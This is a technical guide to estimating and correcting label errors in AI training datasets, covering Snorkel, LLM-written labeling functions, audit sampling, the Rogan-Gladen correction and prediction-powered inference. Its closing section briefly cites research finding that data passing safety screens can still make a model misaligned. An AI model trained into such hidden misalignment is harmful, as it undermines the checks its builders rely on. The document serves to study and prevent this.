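Builders often don't know how accurate each labeler is. Snorkel estimates this from how often the labelers agree, without using any correct labels. A case with three labelers shows how this is possible. Let $c_{ij}$ be the rate at which labelers $i$ and $j$ agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If their errors are independent, then

$$c_{ij} = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

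In the example, the two rules would agree with each other on 62.5 percent of pairs, so $c_{12} = 0.25$. Each rule would agree with the judge on 70 percent, so $c_{13} = c_{23} = 0.40$. These three numbers are enough to find the judge's accuracy:

$$(2a_3 - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{13}\,c_{23}}{c_{12}} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.40}{0.25} = 0.64.$$

The square root is 0.8, so $a_3 = 0.90$, as it should be. The calculation assumes that each labeler does better than chance.

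The formula fails badly if the rules share keywords. Suppose the two rules always agree with each other, so $c_{12} = 1$, while each still agrees with the judge on 70 percent of pairs. The formula then gives the judge an accuracy of 70 percent and the rules an accuracy of 100 percent. Because the rules make the same mistakes, it overestimates their accuracy and underestimates the judge's.

Snorkel tries to detect which labeling functions are correlated and to correct its estimates accordingly. A builder can make these estimates more dependable by checking them against a few hundred human labels.

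On the tasks tested in 2017, weighting the functions instead of combining them without weights improved the final models by an average of 5.81 percent. On four public datasets, including medical texts and images, the final models came within an average of 3.60 percent of models trained on large hand-labeled sets. Written rules are well suited to questions such as whether a sentence says that a drug causes a disease, but less suited to choosing the better of two responses.

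### Heuristics for preference pairs

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tried to extend preference datasets with Snorkel. They kept a small part of each dataset's original labels, used it to find features that correlated with preferred responses, and turned these into labeling functions. Some functions favored responses that were longer, harder to read and more positive in tone, with more numbers and a less varied vocabulary. Others used patterns suggested by GPT-4 and, for one dataset, lists of offensive words.

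These functions were weak, especially on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, where none was more than 60 percent accurate. The function for offensive words reached 60 percent but labeled only 1.3 percent of pairs.

The researchers trained reward models on the original labels alone, then on the original labels plus weighted-vote labels. The last two columns give F1 scores, and the final column shows the best result from several amounts of added data. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, appears in two versions that differ in how its ratings were converted into preferences.

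| Dataset | Accuracy of the vote | Original labels used | F1, original labels only | F1, with added labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 53.0% | 14,472 | 59.5 | no improvement |
| HH-RLHF | 53.0% | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| UltraFeedback, overall ratings | 56.6% | 2,419 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged ratings | 64.5% | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| MT-Bench | 67.8% | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

The added labels mostly helped when there were few original labels, and adding too many could do harm. In the first UltraFeedback row, adding about 21,000 labels lowered the score to 59.3.

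The large gain on MT-Bench came from 16,522 newly generated pairs. It is the least certain result, because the test set had only 386 examples and the scores rose and fell as the researchers added data. Choosing the best of several results on the same test set also makes each gain look somewhat larger than it is.

Combining the functions didn't always beat using one of them. On MT-Bench, the function that chooses the longer response labeled 95 percent of the pairs and was right on 70.0 percent of those. Even with random guesses on the rest, it would have been slightly more accurate than the weighted vote. One reason may be that the functions overlap. For example, longer texts repeat more words, so the length and vocabulary functions often vote together.

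None of the functions checks whether a response is correct. When a user asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, the weighted vote ranked the response "What year?" above "1867". Weights can help a vote combine what its labelers detect, but they can't make up for something all the labelers miss. A vote on safety labels would have the same problem if its labelers checked only length, tone and keywords.

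### Having a model write the rules

Writing many labeling functions by hand takes time, but a language model can write them instead. In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write ten short Python programs for each labeling task, such as detecting spam or deciding whether a review is positive. The prompt described the task, listed the labels and explained how a program should abstain. The researchers combined the programs' labels with Snorkel and trained a small classifier on the combined labels. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on labels that GPT-3.5 had assigned directly, one text at a time.

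The table gives the trained classifiers' scores, which are accuracy except for text-message spam, where the measure is F1.

| Task | GPT-3.5 labels each text | GPT-3.5 writes programs |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer topics | 0.716 | 0.968 |
| French sentiment | 0.611 | 0.690 |
| Medical topics | 0.311 | 0.346 |
| YouTube spam | 0.871 | 0.891 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.641 | 0.660 |
| Text-message spam | 0.907 | 0.900 |
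| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.845 | 0.575 |

The programs did better on five of the eight tasks. The paper reports an average improvement of 12.9 percent, which matches the average over those five tasks alone. The average over all eight is about 2.7 percent.

The programs did much worse on the two sets of English reviews. Many of the programs match keywords, which works when a topic has its own vocabulary, as cancer research does. The meaning of a review depends more on negation, comparison and sarcasm, so the results on reviews are probably a better guide to how such programs would do on safety labels.

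Using GPT-4, a model better at programming, to write the programs raised the score on Yelp to 0.82, above the 0.76 achieved with eight rules written by people.

Labeling the eight datasets directly with GPT-3.5 cost about $26, compared with about 4 cents for the programs. Labeling 7,569 long documents with GPT-4 would have cost more than $1,200, while having it write ten programs cost $0.70.

People can also read and correct the programs, but the experiments used them unedited, so the results don't show how much human review would improve the labels. Reviewers would need to check when the programs abstain as well as what they match. 73 human-written rules together labeled only 41 percent of the text messages, while GPT-4's ten programs labeled all of them. Full coverage is convenient for building a dataset from programs alone, but in a sequence it would leave no unlabeled messages for a judge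 to check.

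## Auditing and correcting a labeled dataset

An audit estimates how many labels in a dataset are wrong and which kinds of text are mislabeled. Suppose a builder has used a rule and a judge to label 100,000 responses as harmful or harmless. The builder first freezes the dataset so that nobody edits it during the audit. People then label a random sample following the guideline, and the builder counts how often the stored labels differ from theirs.

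People who relabel examples for an audit should not see the stored labels. *IncompeBench* (2026), which checked a model's labels for music searches, hid them from its reviewers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labeling form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases people toward that verdict. The auditors in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) built their consensus by correcting a model's labels, so the precision they measured is an upper bound.

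### How many labels to check

For a random sample, the number of checks needed is

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2},$$

where $p$ is the expected error rate, $m$ is the margin of error and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With an expected error rate of 5 percent and a margin of 1 point, $n$ is about 1,825. A margin of half a point would take four times as many checks.

The size of the dataset hardly affects how many labels an audit needs to check. Adjusting for a dataset of only 100,000 labels lowers the number from 1,825 to about 1,790.

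Many audits check 385 items, as *IncompeBench* did. That number comes from setting the assumed error rate $p$ to 0.5 and the margin of error $m$ to 0.05. If the true error rate is 5 percent, 385 checks give a margin of about 2.2 percentage points, which is enough to detect a very bad dataset but not to distinguish an error rate of 4 percent from one of 6 percent.

### Sampling by agreement

A builder with two labelers can do better by sampling separately from the items where they agree and the items where they disagree. Suppose the rule and the judge agree on 90,000 items, and 2 percent of those labels are wrong. They disagree on the other 10,000, where the dataset uses the judge's label, and 30 percent of those labels are wrong.

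| | Items | Error rate | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and judge agree | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 |
| Rule and judge disagree | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Whole dataset | 100,000 | 4.8% | 4,800 |

Errors are 15 times as common where the two labelers disagree as where they agree. But checking only the disagreements would leave 1,800 errors in the dataset, even if people corrected every mistake among those 10,000 labels. Both labelers make these remaining mistakes, so many are probably systematic, and systematic errors do the most harm in training.

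To estimate the overall error rate, the builder weights each group's measured rate by its share of the dataset:

$$\hat e = 0.9\,\hat e_{\text{agree}} + 0.1\,\hat e_{\text{disagree}}.$$

Sampling this way also takes fewer checks. The table shows roughly how many are needed for a margin of 1 point.

| Sampling method | Agreed items | Disputed items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole dataset | about 1,580 | about 180 | 1,760 |
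| Separate samples, in proportion to group size | 1,330 | 150 | 1,480 |
| Separate samples, with extra disputed items | 830 | 300 | 1,130 |

The last method requires the weights because the combined sample would otherwise give an error rate of about 9 percent, nearly twice the true figure.

Checking extra disputed items helps only up to a point. If only 100 of the 1,130 checks went to agreed items, the margin would grow to about 2.5 points. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found a similar problem when they used judges' scores to decide which items people should label. Uneven sampling sometimes helped, but it increased the error when human labels varied among items with confident scores. On preference data, adjusting the allocation with a pilot sample helped in only one of eight settings. They recommend starting by grouping items with similar scores,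 sampling each group in proportion to its size, and taking the weighted average of the human labels.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) audited a dataset of 12,726 labels about product descriptions. An automatic pipeline wrote the labels, and a panel of 21 judge configurations voted on each. The audit covered both the labels that matched the panel's vote and those that didn't. The vote matched the pipeline's label in 88.9 percent of cases, and experts reviewed the other 11.1 percent. The pipeline would be 92.6 percent accurate if every matching label were correct.

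An expert then checked 400 of the agreed labels and overturned 12, all from the 300 on which the judges had split. Weighting split and unanimous votes by how common they were gives an error rate of about 2.4 percent for agreed labels, which lowers the pipeline's estimated accuracy to 90.5 percent.

The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels, but some unanimous labels in the dataset could still be wrong. When a sample of $n$ items contains no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$, which is 3 percent here. Unanimous labels made up 36 percent of the dataset, so they could contain more than 130 errors.

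Agreement hides errors even when the judges are strong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three judges from different companies, each 91 to 93 percent accurate. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

Auditing labels with a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities instead of text. On the errors Jev made most confidently, 96 percent of the judges' verdicts repeated its answer, when about 50 percent would be expected if their errors were independent. A keyword rule may share fewer mistakes with a judge, but a builder can find out only by checking items on which the two agree.

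### When harmful items are rare

A low overall error rate can hide very poor labels for a rare category. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 responses are harmful, and the labeler catches 95 percent of the harmful responses but wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. It mislabels only about 2 percent of the dataset, but 1,980 of the 2,930 responses it flags as harmful, or about 68 percent, are harmless.

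| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 1,980 | 2,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,020 | 97,070 |

Only 950 of the 2,930 flagged responses (about 32 percent) are harmful, so about two thirds of the "harmful" labels are wrong, even though the labels are 98 percent accurate overall. A policy model trained on these labels would be trained to refuse about two harmless examples for every harmful one.

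The builder can measure precision by checking only a few hundred flagged responses. Recall is much harder to measure because the 50 missed responses are spread among 97,070 others. Lawyers face the same problem when they search large document collections for evidence, and they call the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the traditional practice of checking 2,399 unreviewed documents, which gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

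That margin is far too wide here, since 2 percent of 97,070 is about 1,940 responses, twice as many as the labeler caught. A sample of 2,399 would contain about one missed response on average. If it contained exactly one, the whole dataset could plausibly contain anywhere from 1 to about 225 missed responses, which would put recall between 81 and nearly 100 percent. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) also warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 give only a coarse estimate of recall.

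If the judge gives probabilities, the builder can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily from the unflagged responses with the highest probability of harm, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The builder still has to check some responses with a low probability of harm, because the judge's most confident misses will be among them.

### Correcting a measured rate

Builders often want to know how often something occurs, such as harmful prompts in a dataset or refusals from a model. The share that a labeler flags is usually a biased estimate of the true share. In the example above, the labeler flags 2.93 percent of responses, although only 1 percent are harmful.

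If the labeler's error rates are known, the bias can be removed with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $r$ the labeler's recall and $f$ its false alarm rate. The share it flags is $p = \theta r + (1-\theta) f$, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - f}{r - f}.$$

In the example, this is $(0.0293 - 0.02)/(0.95 - 0.02) = 0.01$, the correct rate.

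The difficulty is that $r$ and $f$ also have to come from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the formula to judges and included this uncertainty in the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r-f)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of items the judge labeled, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of truly negative and truly positive items used to measure its errors. With 500 of each, the estimate in the example would be 1 percent with a margin of about 1.3 points, so the true rate could be zero. If people instead labeled 1,000 randomly chosen responses and the estimate used only their labels, the margin would be about 0.6 points.

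The correction is more competitive with using human labels alone when the true rate is near 50 percent and the judge is accurate, but it may still not be better. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

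The formula can also give an impossible negative rate, which happens when $f$ is larger than the share flagged. This occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* for three of four results on film recommendations, where the estimate of false alarms depended on only three labels.

The correction is also useless when a labeler flags nothing, because the corrected rate is then zero or below, whatever the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering assistant whose automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the system's judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the quality check never read the judge's output and failed a conversation only for technical faults, such as a missing reply. An audit should therefore compare some stored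 labels with the labeler's raw output, since a correct verdict can be lost before it reaches the dataset.

### Different groups and changing labelers

The most serious failures occur when one pair of error rates doesn't fit all the data. Suppose 1 percent of the texts in each of two dialects are harmful. The labeler catches 95 percent of the harmful texts in both, but it wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless texts in the first dialect and 6 percent in the second. It therefore flags 2.9 percent of all texts in the first dialect and 6.9 percent in the second. If the builder corrects both figures using the first dialect's error rates, the estimates are 1 percent and 5.3 percent. The raw labels made the second dialect look a little more than twice as harmful as the first, and the correction makes it look more than five times as harmful.

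*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
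| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the estimate much worse, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Using separate error rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. For Gemma's answers, the judge's recall minus its false alarm rate was only 0.09. The formula divides by that difference, so it multiplies any error in the other measurements by about 11.

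Error rates that change over time distort results in the same way as error rates that differ between groups. If a provider updates the judge and its false alarm rate rises from 2 to 3 percent, but the builder keeps using the old rate, the corrected share of harmful responses doubles from 1 to about 2 percent, although the responses have not changed. The builder has to measure the error rates again after any change to the judge, the prompt or the source of the texts, and separately for each group that the results will compare.

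### Correcting model labels with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference corrects an estimate without measuring recall or false alarms. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to get valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model that supplies the labels. A model labels every item, and people label a random sample. The estimate is

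$$\hat\theta = \bar h_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar m_{\text{all}} - \bar m_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average human label, $\bar m$ is the average model label, and $\lambda$ sets how much the model's labels count.

Suppose a judge marks 40 percent of 100,000 responses as refusals. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, the judge marks 41 percent as refusals and people mark 46 percent. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimated refusal rate for the full dataset is $0.46 + (0.40 - 0.41) = 0.45$. The formula lowers the human figure by one percentage point because the judge marks a larger share of responses as refusals in the sample than in the full dataset.

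If the judge and the people disagree on 9 percent of the sample, the margin of error is about 1.8 points. With the human labels alone, the margin would be 3.1 points, and people would have to label about 2,800 responses to reduce it to 1.8.

According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the model's labels are biased. But a poor choice of $\lambda$ can make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. In the earlier example with 1 percent harmful responses, the labeler makes about twice as many errors as there are harmful responses. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would make the margin about 40 percent wider than with human labels alone, while the best value, about 0.32, would make it about 16 percent narrower.

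Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on a sample from the dataset being measured. If people labeled an older batch with a different share of refusals, the result can be biased. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula is still valid in that case if the judge's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for a builder who can label a random sample of the current dataset, since it doesn't depend on old error rates.

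A single correction for the whole dataset can still hide differences between its parts. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) samples and corrects separately within subdomains, which helps when the judge's accuracy varies between them. But this may be only slightly more precise than ordinary stratified sampling. In the main tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, after items were grouped by the judge's score, the best fixed correction of this kind reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent.

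Neither correction changes any individual label. A builder who learns that the true refusal rate is 45 percent, not 40, still doesn't know which labels are wrong, and the policy model trains on those labels. How to repair them depends on the kind of error. If the errors share a topic or phrase, the builder can search for similar items and relabel them. This search won't find random errors, so *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) recommends either reporting them or relabeling the whole dataset with a better prompt or model. After a repair, the builder needs a fresh sample to check the result, because the old one guided the changes.

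### When groups of people disagree

Both corrections normally assume that each item has one correct label. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) instead estimates a separate average for each group of annotators. For example, it estimates how offensive a set of comments is to people aged 50 and over, without treating their disagreement with younger people as an error.

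Perspective-driven inference starts with a random sample of human labels. It then predicts for which groups the model's labels will be least accurate, collects more human labels from those groups, and weights the results to account for the uneven sampling. The test used 1,000 offensiveness ratings, with GPT-5.2 as the model and 200 human labels per trial. The table shows how often each method's confidence intervals contained the true group average, and how far the estimates were from it.

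| Method | Intervals containing the true average, all age groups | Average error, all age groups | Average error, age 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, no examples | 11.7% | 20.1 points | 27.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 told to answer as a member of the group | 13.3% | 19.7 points | 28.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, random sampling | 95.0% | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| Perspective-driven inference | 95.0% | 6.0 points | 5.2 points |

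The human labels helped enormously, while asking the model to imitate a group hardly helped. The evidence that it helps to choose whom to ask is much weaker. The new method for choosing did slightly better for the oldest group but worse on average, and each result comes from only 20 trials. It can also use up labels on a group whose members disagree with one another, because it can't distinguish that disagreement from a model's failure to represent the group.

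A builder can use the same idea to audit a preference dataset for differences between groups of users. This requires enough human labels from each group. In the offensiveness test, only about 26 of the 200 labels came from people aged 50 and over.

### What to record

Another person should be able to draw the same sample, apply the same guideline and reach the same error rate. For that, the builder needs to keep:

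- the guideline and its version, with each annotator's label from before any discussion
- the rule's version, including its normalization steps, and any recorded derivations
- the judge's exact model name, settings and run dates
- the full prompt and the raw outputs
- every excluded item and the reason for excluding it
- abstentions and failed calls, counted separately
- errors, abstentions and failures for each category, such as topic, language and the model that wrote the response
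- the random seed, the size of each group sampled and the weights used

Rao and Callison-Burch publish many of these details, including the dates of their runs, the judges' temperatures and the fact that they used undated model names. They also say they excluded abstentions and failed calls from their accuracy figures, so different tables cover slightly different items. A reader who didn't know this might mistake a change in the items for a change in accuracy.

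An audit of the finished dataset can't detect which responses were excluded from it. If the builder began with 110,000 responses and dropped 10,000 that the judge declined to label, the remaining labels could all be correct while the dataset lacked most of the original examples on a dangerous topic. Totals alone can hide this gap, as they would have for Lyu and Rahmani's labeler, whose failures were concentrated in harmful requests about self-harm.

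Fiedler recommends reporting corrected rates along with the correction method, the size of the human sample, and the labeler's recall and false alarm rate with confidence intervals. The report should also state whether those error rates came from the same group or model as the corrected rate.

### Testing the trained model

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) also reports that data which weakens a model's safety often looks benign, and identifies failed tool calls and direct responses as possible sources.

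Checking more labels won't solve this problem, because every label in such data could be correct under the guideline. The builder therefore has to test the policy model before and after training. The tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and tasks unrelated to the dataset, since training on a narrow subject can change a model's behavior elsewhere. If the model gets worse, the builder can retrain it repeatedly, leaving out a different source or category each time, to find which part of the data is responsible.
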